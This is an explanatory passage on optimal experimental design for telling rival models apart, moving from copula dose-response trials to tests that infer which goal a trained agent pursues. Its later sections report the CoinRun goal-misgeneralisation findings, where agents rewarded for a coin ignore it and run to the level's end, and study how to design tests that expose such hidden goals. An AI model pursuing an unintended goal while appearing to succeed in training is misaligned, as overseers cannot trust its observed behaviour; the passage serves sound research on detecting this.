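Perrone, Rappold and Müller (2016), in *Optimal discrimination design for copula models*, avoid a presumed-true copula in another way. They mix the two copulas into one larger model,

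$$C=\alpha\,C_1+(1-\alpha)\,C_2,$$

and look for the design that estimates the mixing share $\alpha$ most precisely. This is close to what Stigler did for polynomials, with an artificial parent model that contains both rivals. Their example also has efficacy and toxicity as yes-or-no responses, and they let the strength of dependence change with the dose. Designs meant for estimating all the parameters well turned out to be poor at estimating $\alpha$, with efficiency losses between 34 and 55 per cent.

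The mixture approach also requires nominal values, including one for $\alpha$, and it depends on choosing the right pair of copulas. When Perrone and colleagues designed for a mixture of the Frank and Gumbel copulas but the true model was a mixture of Joe and Clayton, the design lost 34 per cent of its efficiency. The design for Clayton and Gumbel lost at most about 16 per cent across the pairs they tried. Deldossi and colleagues prefer KL-optimality because it compares the two candidate models directly, without adding a third that was never proposed to describe the patients.

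### The simulation

Deldossi and colleagues generated 5,000 samples from each copula and counted how often a test picked the correct copula. They compared the two-dose design with a uniform design that assigns a fifth of the patients to each of the doses −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

For each sample they fitted $\theta$ in both models by maximum likelihood and took the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Neither model contains the other, so this statistic doesn't follow the usual chi-squared distribution. They simulated its distribution twice, once with Clayton as the null hypothesis and once with Gumbel, following an approach that D. R. Cox proposed in the 1960s. This gave each model a p-value, and they accepted the model with the larger one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

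| Patients | Two-dose design, Clayton true | Two-dose design, Gumbel true | Uniform design, Clayton true | Uniform design, Gumbel true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 60.5 | 32.6 |
| 200 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 67.5 | 43.1 |
| 500 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 92.8 | 81.1 |

The two-dose design does about equally well whichever model is true, as the criterion predicts. With the rival's $\theta$ refitted, the design yields 0.0159 nats per patient if Clayton is true and 0.0154 if Gumbel is. Reaching expected odds of 100 to 1 would take about 300 patients either way.

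The result depends largely on the few patients who have efficacy without toxicity. Suppose an experimenter ignored the likelihoods and counted only these patients, choosing Gumbel if more of them were at −0.793, Clayton if more were at −0.050, and tossing a coin if the counts were equal. With 100 patients in total, this rule would be right about 65 per cent of the time if Clayton is true and 70 per cent if Gumbel is. With 500, it would be right about 91 and 96 per cent of the time. The full test does only a little better. A handful of misrecorded outcomes could therefore change which model is chosen, as with the logit and probit curves.

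### Why the uniform design did so badly under one model

The uniform design assigns 40 per cent of its patients to doses 0.5 and 1, where toxicity is more than 99 per cent certain and the two copulas give almost the same probabilities. Its dose of −0.5 is also a poor choice. The probability of efficacy alone there is 1.2 per cent under Gumbel and 0.5 per cent under Clayton, so each patient with that outcome multiplies the odds in favour of Gumbel by less than 3. If Gumbel is true, about three quarters of the efficacy-only patients in the uniform design are at this dose.

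Both problems lower the criterion for the uniform design, which yields about 0.0073 nats per patient if Clayton is true and 0.0059 if Gumbel is. These are 46 and 38 per cent of the two-dose design's values. Under Clayton, the simulation agrees well with this. Five hundred patients in the uniform design should separate the models about as well as 230 in the two-dose design. In the simulation, the test was right 81.2 per cent of the time with 500 patients in the uniform design, and 82.3 per cent with 200 in the two-dose design.

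When the data come from the Gumbel model, the criterion explains much less of the test's performance. By the criterion, 500 patients in the uniform design should provide about as much information as 190 in the two-dose design. Yet the test was right only 63.4 per cent of the time with those 500 patients, compared with 84.0 per cent with 200 in the two-dose design. With 100 patients, the uniform design did worse than chance. The test picked Clayton in 60.5 per cent of the samples that came from Clayton and in 67.4 per cent of those that came from Gumbel. A lack of information shouldn't make a test pick a model more often when that model is false.

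The 32.6 per cent is probably due in part to the decision rule. In about 72 per cent of Gumbel samples of this size, the uniform design contains no patient with efficacy alone. Both copulas then usually fit best in the limit of very large $\theta$, where they become identical, so the two likelihoods are almost tied. The choice of model depends on how the comparison of p-values settles such near-ties, and it seems to have favoured Clayton. An experimenter who checked the uniform design only on data from the Clayton model would have missed this problem, which is a good reason to simulate a design under both hypotheses before using it.

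### How far the evidence goes

Deldossi and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had evaluated a discrimination criterion this way, although Dette and Titoff had simulated the power of T-optimal designs for Gaussian responses. The copula study provides direct evidence that a KL-optimal design improves model selection when the response has more than two categories, but it tested the design under favourable conditions. The data came from the same nominal values as the design, and the test treated the five coefficients of the efficacy and toxicity curves as known. A real trial would have to estimate them, and two doses are too few for that because the efficacy curve alone has three coefficients.

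The two-dose design was also compared with only one other design, which was easy to beat. Dropping that design's two highest doses and dividing the patients equally among −1, −0.5 and 0 would raise its yield to about 0.0106 nats if Clayton is true and 0.0095 if Gumbel is. That is still well below the two-dose design's yield, but it closes more than a third of the gap and requires knowing only that high doses are nearly always toxic. The simulation covered one set of curves and one very strong level of dependence, so the size of the improvement may be different for other drugs.

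The example is also medically odd. Toxicity is more probable than efficacy at every dose, and no dose gives more than 1.5 per cent of patients efficacy without toxicity. More than half of the patients in the two-dose design would receive a dose that harms 90 per cent of those who receive it. The 2019 article addresses this danger with a modified criterion, PKL-optimality, which selects the most informative doses subject to a constraint that protects patients from dangerous ones. In a further simulation, Deldossi and colleagues found that the constrained design could still tell the two copulas apart.

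## Two goals and an agent with three actions

An agent's choice among several actions is a category with no natural order, like the four patient outcomes in the copula example. The example below uses made-up probabilities that are simple enough to check by hand. The agent can go left, go right or jump. In each run the experimenter places it in test A, B or C and records one action, so the example doesn't cover behaviour over many steps. Each goal hypothesis predicts the probabilities of left, right and jump, listed in that order. Test C is test B with the goals exchanged.

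| Test | Goal 1 predicts | Goal 2 predicts | KL if goal 1 is true | KL if goal 2 is true | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.792 | 0.327 | 0.168 |
| C | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.327 | 0.792 | 0.168 |

The KL divergences are in nats. The squared distance is the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities, summed over the three actions.

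An experimenter who assumes goal 1 is true should run test B, and one who assumes goal 2 is true should run test C. An experimenter who used squared distance would choose test A.

### The rare action in test B

With goal 1 true, the three actions contribute to test B's score as follows:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.50}{0.79}+0.2\ln\frac{0.20}{0.20}+0.3\ln\frac{0.30}{0.01}=-0.229+0+1.020=0.792\text{ nats}.$$

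The whole score comes from the jump, which is 30 times as probable under goal 1 as under goal 2. A move to the left is weak evidence for goal 2, multiplying the odds on goal 1 by 0.63, and a move to the right leaves the odds unchanged. If goal 2 is true, jumps almost never happen, and the average falls to 0.327 nats.

Squared distance doesn't reflect this because it gives a rise from 0.01 to 0.30 the same weight as a rise from 0.50 to 0.79. Test A has larger changes in probability, but none of its actions multiplies the odds by more than 3.5.

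Test B's lead depends on goal 2 giving a jump a probability of 0.01. If that probability were 0.02, and that of a move to the left 0.78, test B's score would drop from 0.792 to 0.590 nats, and test A would be the better choice. An experimenter can rarely be sure of such a small probability. Pitis shows that the softmax gives every action some positive probability, so the divergence stays finite, but how small the probability gets depends on the inverse temperature.

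### Why the T-criterion fails on action labels

The T-criterion compares mean responses, so the experimenter would first have to turn the actions into numbers. If left, right and jump are coded as 1, 2 and 3, test A has a mean of 1.4 under goal 1 and 1.9 under goal 2, which gives a squared gap of 0.25. Test B has means of 1.80 and 1.22, which give a squared gap of 0.336. Test C has the same squared gap as B, so both score higher than A under this coding.

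Coding the same actions as 1, 3 and 2 changes the answer. The means in test A become 1.5 and 2.5, with a squared gap of 1.0. The means in test B become 1.70 and 1.41, with a squared gap of 0.084. Test A now has by far the larger gap, although neither the agent nor the predictions have changed.

For any codes $c_L$, $c_R$ and $c_J$, the squared gaps are

$$\text{A: }0.25\,(c_L-c_R)^2,\qquad \text{B and C: }0.0841\,(c_J-c_L)^2 .$$

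The experimenter can therefore get any ranking of the tests by choosing the codes. Giving left and right the same code makes test A worthless, and giving left and jump the same code makes tests B and C worthless.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, used the term *nominal scale* for numerals that serve only as names, such as the numbers on football players' shirts. Interchanging two such numerals loses no information, so a suitable statistic must stay the same when they are interchanged. Counts do, but means don't, because they need a scale with equal intervals. Stevens accepted that psychologists often get useful results by averaging ranks, but ranks have an order, which the actions left, right and jump lack.

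Renumbering the three actions doesn't change the KL divergence, because the divergence uses only their probabilities and the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum. Renumbering doesn't change the squared distance either, but squared distance undervalues rare actions.

### The price of presuming the wrong goal

Suppose the experimenter wants enough runs for the expected log-likelihood ratio to reach $\ln 20$, or odds of 20 to 1. If goal 1 is true, that takes $2.996/0.792=3.8$ runs of test B, but 9.2 runs of test C. An experimenter who wrongly assumed goal 2 would have chosen C, which is only 41 per cent efficient. The loss of efficiency is the same if goal 2 is true and the experimenter chose B.

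Test A takes 4.8 runs whichever goal is true, so it is 79 per cent efficient in both directions. Dividing the runs equally between B and C would be only 71 per cent efficient. A is also the best choice under an equally weighted average of the two directions, which is a special case of the criterion that Tommasi and Lopez-Fidalgo (2010) proposed in *Bayesian optimum designs for discriminating between models with any distribution*.

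These figures are averages, and the evidence from a single run of test B varies widely. If goal 1 is true, an experimenter who kept testing until the odds for it reached 20 to 1 would need on average about 5.6 runs of B or 9.7 of C. The figure for B is well above 3.8 because its evidence comes in large steps. One jump and one move to the left, in either order, give odds of only 19 to 1, and the next jump takes the odds far past 20 to 1.

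With a fixed number of runs, a high divergence under goal 1 doesn't even mean that the experimenter will usually recognise goal 1. Take four runs, and choose whichever goal gives the data the higher likelihood, tossing a coin if they tie:

| Test | Wrong if goal 1 is true | Wrong if goal 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13% | 13% |
| B | 24% | 4% |
| C | 4% | 24% |

In test B this rule selects goal 1 whenever the agent jumps at least once. An agent with goal 1 never jumps in four runs 24 per cent of the time, while an agent with goal 2 jumps at least once only 4 per cent of the time. Test B therefore rarely gives a false verdict for goal 1. This fits Stein's lemma, in which the divergence with goal 1 true determines how fast that error shrinks as runs are added. An experimenter who mainly wants to avoid overlooking goal 1 in a short experiment should prefer test C, even though the KL-criterion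 ranks test B higher when goal 1 is presumed true.

### When the direction hardly matters

As with the enzyme models, the two directions nearly agree when the predictions are close, and a series expansion shows why. Let the first hypothesis give action $a$ probability $p_a$ and the other $p_a+\delta_a$, where the $\delta_a$ add up to zero. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$D(p\,\|\,p+\delta)=\frac12\sum_a\frac{\delta_a^2}{p_a}-\frac13\sum_a\frac{\delta_a^3}{p_a^2}+\cdots,$$

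$$D(p+\delta\,\|\,p)=\frac12\sum_a\frac{\delta_a^2}{p_a}-\frac16\sum_a\frac{\delta_a^3}{p_a^2}+\cdots.$$

The two directions of the divergence have the same quadratic leading term and differ only in cubic and higher terms. Halving every $\delta_a$ therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter and the difference between directions to about an eighth.

If goal 2's prediction in test B is moved nine tenths of the way towards goal 1's, it becomes (0.529, 0.200, 0.271). The divergence is then 0.00231 nats if goal 1 is true and 0.00227 if goal 2 is. The two values now differ by less than 2 per cent, down from a factor of 2.4, so the experimenter can presume either goal true. But each run gives so little evidence that reaching expected odds of 20 to 1 takes about 1,300 runs.

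The expansion is not useful for the original test B. Its leading term is 0.22 when $p$ is goal 1's prediction, but dividing by 0.01 inflates it to 4.26 when $p$ is goal 2's. An experimenter should check both directions whenever one hypothesis gives an action a probability close to zero.

### Why one test is enough for fixed hypotheses

So far, neither goal has had free parameters, so the KL-criterion is a weighted average of the scores in the table, as it was for the two fixed saturating curves:

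$$I_{21}(\xi)=0.626\,\xi(A)+0.792\,\xi(B)+0.327\,\xi(C).$$

The best design therefore assigns every run to test B. Moving a tenth of the runs to test A would lose 0.017 nats per run with no benefit.

The same holds when the aim is to keep the larger of the two error probabilities low. In *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012) studied experiments with a fixed, large number of observations. They proved that for two fully specified hypotheses, repeating one test makes this error probability shrink as fast as possible, so neither mixing tests nor adapting them to earlier results improves the rate. They also give an example with three hypotheses in which adapting does help.

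The best test for this purpose is the one with the largest *Chernoff information*,

$$\max_{0\le s\le 1}\;-\ln\sum_a p_1(a)^s\,p_2(a)^{1-s},$$

which is the same whichever goal is true. It is 0.164 for test A and 0.131 for B and C, so the experimenter should repeat test A. Squared distance happens to choose the same test here, but it would go on doing so if goal 2 made a jump in test B a million times rarer, when a single jump would settle the matter.

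### A rival with a free inverse temperature

Specifying both hypotheses completely requires assuming how consistently the agent pursues its goal, which is measured by the inverse temperature $\beta$. Researchers often make this assumption. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on choosing environments that reveal an agent's reward, treats $\beta$ as given. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards from the behaviour of competing players, says that assuming a known temperature is often unrealistic.

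MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead choose the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's behaviour from the goal. In their example, a mouse moves towards cheese with probability 0.8, where reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is $\beta=\ln 2$, which predicts the mouse's behaviour better than random guessing by 0.19 nats per choice. They use this improvement as their measure of how goal-directed the mouse is.

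A second constructed case shows what this freedom does to a design. There are two tests, E and F, with two actions in each. Goal 1 is presumed true and predicts the first action with probability 0.9 in test E and 0.5 in test F. Under goal 2, the first action is worth 2 more than the second in both tests, so the rival predicts it with the same probability in each:

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta}},\qquad \beta\ge 0.$$

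The experimenter can't learn anything from either test alone. With $\beta=1.10$ the rival predicts 0.9 and matches goal 1 exactly in test E, and with $\beta=0$ it predicts 0.5 and matches in test F. Each one-test design therefore scores zero. But no single $\beta$ works for both tests:

| Rival's $\beta$ | Rival's $q$ | Divergence in test E | Divergence in test F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.368 | 0 |
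| 0.46 | 0.715 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 1.10 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.511 |

As $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1.10, the divergence falls in test E and rises in test F. The largest divergence is smallest at $\beta=0.46$, where both tests give 0.102 nats. No design can score higher than this, by the same argument used for the cubic and its best line.

The shares follow from requiring $\beta=0.46$ to be the rival's best fit. At that value the rival's probability is 0.185 too low in test E and 0.215 too high in test F. For the errors to cancel,

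$$0.185\,\xi(E)=0.215\,\xi(F),$$

which puts 54 per cent of the runs in test E and 46 per cent in test F. The best-fitting $q$ is simply the average of 0.9 and 0.5 with these weights.

The equivalence theorem confirms that the 54/46 design is optimal. Under this design the rival has a unique best fit, and the divergence from it equals the criterion value, 0.102 nats, in both tests, so neither test exceeds that value. The one-test designs fail this check. With all runs in test E, for example, the best fit is $\beta=1.10$ and the criterion value is zero, but the divergence in test F is 0.511 nats.

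The exact shares matter little. An even split gives 0.1017 nats and is more than 99 per cent efficient. Leaving out one of the tests is the serious mistake, and it is easy to make. An experimenter who fixed the rival's $\beta$ at 1.10 would put every run in test F, expecting 0.511 nats per run and odds of 20 to 1 after about six runs. But the agent would choose each action about half the time, which a defender of goal 2 could explain by saying that the agent pursues that goal very carelessly. With $\beta$ free, reaching those odds takes about 29 runs of the mixed design.

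### The same calculation in information theory

The 54/46 mix also solves a standard communication problem. A noisy channel turns each input symbol into a random output, and its *capacity* is the most information per use that the output can carry about the input when the sender chooses how often to send each symbol. Here the tests are the inputs and the agent's actions are the outputs. The rival predicts the same action probabilities in both tests, so evidence against it is evidence that the agent's action depends on the test. The criterion is therefore the information that the action carries about the test, and the best design is the mix of tests that achieves the channel's capacity.

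Nakagawa, Watabe and Sabu (2016), in *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution that Achieves the Channel Capacity*, give the condition for the best mix of inputs, which is that the divergence from each input's output distribution to the average output distribution is the same for every input in use and no larger for any other. The equivalence theorem gives the same condition for designs. Capacity also equals the smallest worst-case divergence, a result that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits to Gallager and Ryabko, and this equality corresponds to the saddle point.

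The match is exact only because the value gap is the same in both tests and a positive $\beta$ gives the rival the required $q$. If the gaps were 2 and 4, the rival would predict different probabilities in the two tests, and the experimenter would have to use the equivalence theorem directly.

### How much freedom the rival should have

The size of the value gap does not affect the design, because a change in $\beta$ compensates for it, but the ratio between the gaps strongly affects it. If goal 2 had a gap of 2 in test E and none in test F, it would match goal 1 in both tests at $\beta=1.10$, and every mix would score zero.

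One goal's predictions are much harder to imitate with the other's when the two goals favour opposite actions. If goal 2 favoured the second action in test E, the closest it could come to goal 1's prediction of 0.9 would be 0.5, at $\beta=0$, and test E alone would yield 0.368 nats. This depends on ruling out negative values of $\beta$. MacDermott and colleagues allow them, so their measure rates a mouse that always avoids the cheese as highly as one that always reaches it. If $\beta$ can be negative, a rival goal can match any probability in a test with two actions of unequal value. The experimenter should therefore include $\beta\ge 0$ in the goal hypothesis, since an agent that reliably avoids something isn't pursuing it.

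The rival must also use the same $\beta$ in every test, or goal 2 would again fit both exactly. Comparing choices between pairs of goals is one way to check for a consistent scale. Under the softmax, the log-odds of choosing X over Z equals the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on trained agents by fitting a score for each goal to three quarters of the data and predicting the choices in the remaining quarter.

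With $\beta$ as the only free parameter, two tests are always enough, however many are available. The divergence in each test is a convex function of $\beta$, so the largest divergence across the tests is smallest either at the minimum of one curve or where two curves cross. Rivals with more free parameters can need more tests. At the extreme, the experimenter specifies no goal, and the rival can have any reward for each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting each reward to the logarithm of the action's observed probability then fits the behaviour perfectly. It also cites a 2021 proof that observing the agent in two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if the actions' consequences differ enough between the environments.

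### The three-action tests again

Freeing $\beta$ also changes the choice among tests A, B and C. Presume goal 1 true, and let goal 2's inverse temperature be any non-negative multiple of the one behind its predictions in the first table. The scores for repeating a single test become:

| Test | Goal 2's $\beta$ fixed | Goal 2's $\beta$ free |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.626 | 0.297 |
| B | 0.792 | 0.052 |
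| C | 0.327 | 0.237 |

Test B drops from first to last. Its high score depended on goal 2 predicting almost no jumps, which happens only if the agent pursues goal 2 consistently. At about a tenth of the original $\beta$, goal 2 predicts (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), which is close to goal 1's (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). Test A keeps nearly half its score because the goals favour opposite directions there, so goal 2's closest prediction to goal 1's is random choice.

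A mix of tests does better than any of the three alone. Goal 2 fits best with $\beta=0$ in test A and with about 2.3 times the original $\beta$ in test C, so no single value is best for both. The optimal design puts 36 per cent of the runs in test A and 64 per cent in test C. Goal 2 then fits best overall with 0.56 times the original $\beta$. At that value, the divergence is 0.405 nats per run in both A and C, so the design also yields 0.405. The divergence in test B is only 0.30, so B gets no runs.

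## A game agent trained to reach a coin

The best-known case of two goals that fit the same training behaviour comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game, with a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no other reward. The network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to the end wall.

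The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

### Why the training levels score zero

The two goal hypotheses are "get the coin" and "reach the end". In every training level the coin is at the end, so both goals give each action the same value. The softmax therefore gives the same action probabilities under both goals at every step, and any design that uses only training levels scores zero, whichever goal the experimenter assumes is true. Watching the agent succeed in all 100,000 levels would provide no evidence for one goal over the other.

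*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the corresponding result for training. If the training environment does not distinguish between two goals, the trained agent may pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

However, a level that is useless for training can still help an observer tell which goal an agent has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the coin, and one passes a bell, which the unintended goal also rewards. An agent that takes the bell route loses no reward, so training can't discourage it. But a coin-seeker would take each route half the time, while a bell-seeker might take the bell route 90 per cent of the time. These probabilities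 are the same as in the cleaning robot example, so one run yields on average 0.368 nats if the agent seeks the bell and 0.511 if it seeks only the coin.

Adding some levels that separate the goals can change what the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralisation. But in two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training still failed until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals.

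### Where to put the coin

An agent that only heads for the end of a level will still touch a coin in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the standard agent did better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it was seeking the coin.

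Suppose the coin is placed at random and the experimenter records only whether the agent gets it. Assume that the probability of success is 0.555 under the end hypothesis and 0.95 under the coin hypothesis. A run then yields 0.67 nats if the end hypothesis is true and 0.40 if the coin hypothesis is. If the coin instead lies on a side ledge that an end-seeker would reach only 5 per cent of the time, a run yields 2.65 nats whichever hypothesis is true. Compared with the ledge, random placement is about 25 per cent efficient if the end hypothesis is true and 15 per cent if the coin hypothesis is.

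Moving the coin doesn't separate "run to the right" from "run to the end wall". Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour wherever the coin is, so all these levels score zero for that pair. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "run to the right".

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, so it followed colour rather than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the agents also navigated mazes by sight but tended to follow shape more than colour. An experimenter who assumed one of these hypotheses was true, based on results from a similar agent, could easily have chosen the wrong one.

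### The divergence between whole runs

Recording only whether the agent gets the coin discards most of the run. The full record is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_H,a_H)$. Write $\pi_g(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$. Let $\nu$ be the distribution of starting states and $P$ the environment's dynamics, which give the probability of each next state. The trajectory then has probability

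$$p_g(\tau)=\nu(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_g(a_h\mid s_h)\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$

The goal affects only the agent's choices. The starting distribution and the dynamics are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio:

$$\ln\frac{p_1(\tau)}{p_2(\tau)}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ln\frac{\pi_1(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_2(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

To get the KL divergence, average this sum over trajectories from an agent with goal 1. In any given state, averaging over the action gives the ordinary divergence between two categorical distributions. Averaging over the states then gives

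$$D(p_1\,\|\,p_2)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d_{1,h}(s)\,D\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $d_{1,h}(s)$ is the probability that an agent with goal 1 is in state $s$ at step $h$.

The dynamics still matter, because they determine which states the agent reaches and how valuable its actions are. An experimenter with a simulator can estimate the divergence by running agents with goal 1, adding up the per-step divergences along each run and averaging the totals. Once the real agent has acted, the experimenter needs only the two sets of action probabilities to compute the likelihood ratio.

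The formula assumes the state includes everything that influences the agent's choice. This is reasonable for the CoinRun agent, whose network had no memory and received only the current image. For an agent with memory, $s$ has to be the whole history.

The hypothesis presumed true now also determines how much weight each state gets. A fork shows how large this effect can be. At the first step, the agent turns left with probability 0.9 under goal 1 and 0.2 under goal 2. After a left turn, both goals predict the same behavior. After a right turn, the agent chooses once more between two actions, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under goal 1 and (0.1, 0.9) under goal 2. This second choice yields 1.76 nats whichever goal is true, but only if the agent reaches it.

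| | First step | Second step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 true | 1.15 | 0.1 × 1.76 = 0.18 | 1.32 nats |
| Goal 2 true | 1.36 | 0.8 × 1.76 = 1.41 | 2.77 nats |

Most of the difference between the two totals comes from how often the agent turns right. An experimenter who presumes goal 1 is true would do better to start the agent in the right-hand branch, where a single step yields 1.76 nats, compared with 1.32 for the whole fork. The full fork is better if the experimenter presumes goal 2 is true.

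CoinRun has the same asymmetry. Touching the coin ends the episode, so a coin-seeker rarely gets past it. An end-seeker that misses the coin keeps running right, and each step where it could turn back but doesn't is more evidence against the coin hypothesis. These later steps add a lot to the expected evidence if the experimenter presumes the end hypothesis true, and little otherwise.

### Predictions close to certainty

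Trained agents can be very consistent, so a goal hypothesis may predict one action almost with certainty. If a rival hypothesis gives an action zero probability, the divergence can be infinite, so experimenters usually assume a small minimum probability for every action.

Suppose there are four actions and the two goals favour different ones. With a floor of $\varepsilon$, each hypothesis gives its favourite action probability $1-3\varepsilon$ and the other three $\varepsilon$ each. The divergence is

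$$D=(1-4\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-3\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 4.39 nats for a floor of 0.01 and 6.88 for a floor of 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 2.3 nats, although the agent's most likely actions stay the same.

The floor can therefore determine which test is better. A run of eight steps, each with the probabilities of test A in the three-action example, yields 8 × 0.626 = 5.01 nats. That makes it better than this one-step test if the floor is 0.01 but worse if the floor is 0.001, and few experimenters could say which floor is right. The floor also affects how confident the experimenter will be afterwards. One action in the one-step test can give odds of 97 to 1 with the higher floor and 997 to 1 with the lower one.

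Treating the rival's floor as a free parameter removes most of this dependence. The rival can then predict uniform choice, as it can with a free inverse temperature, so the one-step test can never yield more than $\ln 4=1.39$ nats. It yields 1.22 nats if the presumed-true floor is 0.01 and 1.36 if it is 0.001. If goal 2's inverse temperature is also free in the eight-step run, that run yields 2.37 nats, so it is the better test for either floor.

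Langosco and colleagues analysed simulated paths through a grid with four possible moves. They assumed that an agent takes the action its goal favours with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks one of the four at random. They handled the problem by averaging the likelihood over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If two goals favour different actions at every step, and the agent always takes the one goal 1 favours, the odds for goal 1 are 5 to 1 after one step, 21 to 1 after two and 85 to 1 after three. Each later step multiplies the odds by about four, the same limit as before.

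The training levels score zero, but the experimenter can still use them to estimate how often the agent departs from its favourite action. Both goals predict the same favourite action there, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which goal is true. The estimate may be too low for unfamiliar levels, where the agent could make more mistakes.

An unknown floor is one example of a condition that affects an experiment's result along with the hypothesis being tested. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (Fotias, 2026) studies such experiments. In one example, the result would always identify the correct hypothesis out of four if the condition were known, but is compatible with all four when it isn't. The paper's method chooses the experiment that rules out the most hypotheses on average, while limiting the risk of ruling out the true one. Fotias applied it to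 underground flow and methane chemistry.

### An agent that follows neither goal

Both criteria assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. If the agent's actual action probabilities are $q$, the expected log-likelihood ratio per observation is

$$\sum_a q(a)\,\ln\frac{p_1(a)}{p_2(a)}=D(q\,\|\,p_2)-D(q\,\|\,p_1).$$

The evidence therefore favours whichever hypothesis is closer to $q$ in KL divergence, however poor both are.

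For example, an agent in test B of the three-action example might jump 80 per cent of the time and go left or right 10 per cent of the time each. The predicted share of jumps is 30 per cent under goal 1 and 1 per cent under goal 2. The divergence from the agent's behaviour is 0.55 nats to goal 1's predictions and 3.23 nats to goal 2's. Each run therefore favours goal 1 by 2.68 nats on average, more than three times the 0.79 nats expected from an agent that had goal 1. After 20 runs with 16 jumps, two moves left and two right, the odds for goal 1 over goal 2 would exceed $10^{23}$ to 1.

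The likelihood ratio can't reveal the problem, because it only compares the two hypotheses. A goodness-of-fit test compares the favoured hypothesis with the data. Pearson's chi-squared test, for instance, adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Goal 1 predicts 10 moves left, 4 right and 6 jumps in 20 runs, so

$$\frac{(2-10)^2}{10}+\frac{(2-4)^2}{4}+\frac{(16-6)^2}{6}=24.1 .$$

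With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.000006. The experimenter should reject goal 1 as well as goal 2.

Some designs don't allow such a check. A goal with a free inverse temperature can fit a single two-action test perfectly, as with tests E and F, so the experimenter needs more than one test. Whole trajectories have too many possible outcomes to count, but the experimenter can simulate runs under the favoured hypothesis and see whether the real run's log-likelihood is unusually low compared with theirs.

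Langosco and colleagues used a third, very broad hypothesis instead. They compared a mixture of goal-seeking agents, one for each target square in the grid, with a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed rules for reacting to what's in front of them. Simulated paths towards the wrong square had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. This approach can identify some behaviour that isn't directed at any goal, but they note that it soon becomes too hard to compute in larger environments.

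*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports a held-out check of the softmax. The fitted scores correctly predicted, for 89.73 per cent of pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. That is a good result for agents in unfamiliar mazes, but the check covers only the direction of each preference. A hypothesis could pass it and still assign badly wrong probabilities to rare actions, and those errors can dominate the KL divergence.

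Methods that narrow down a list of hypotheses may not detect this kind of failure either. Fotias's proposed method always keeps at least one hypothesis. Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, cite versions of T-optimality for cases where neither proposed model is true. Such a design may make the choice between the models more reliable, but the experimenter still needs to check whether the chosen model fits.

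### Current work on choosing environments

No published study seems to use T-optimality or KL-optimality to test a trained agent's goals. The closest statistical papers are about other problems. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) uses reinforcement learning to construct designs for ordinary statistical models, and Pagnier and colleagues design light signals to distinguish models of light-sensitive proteins.

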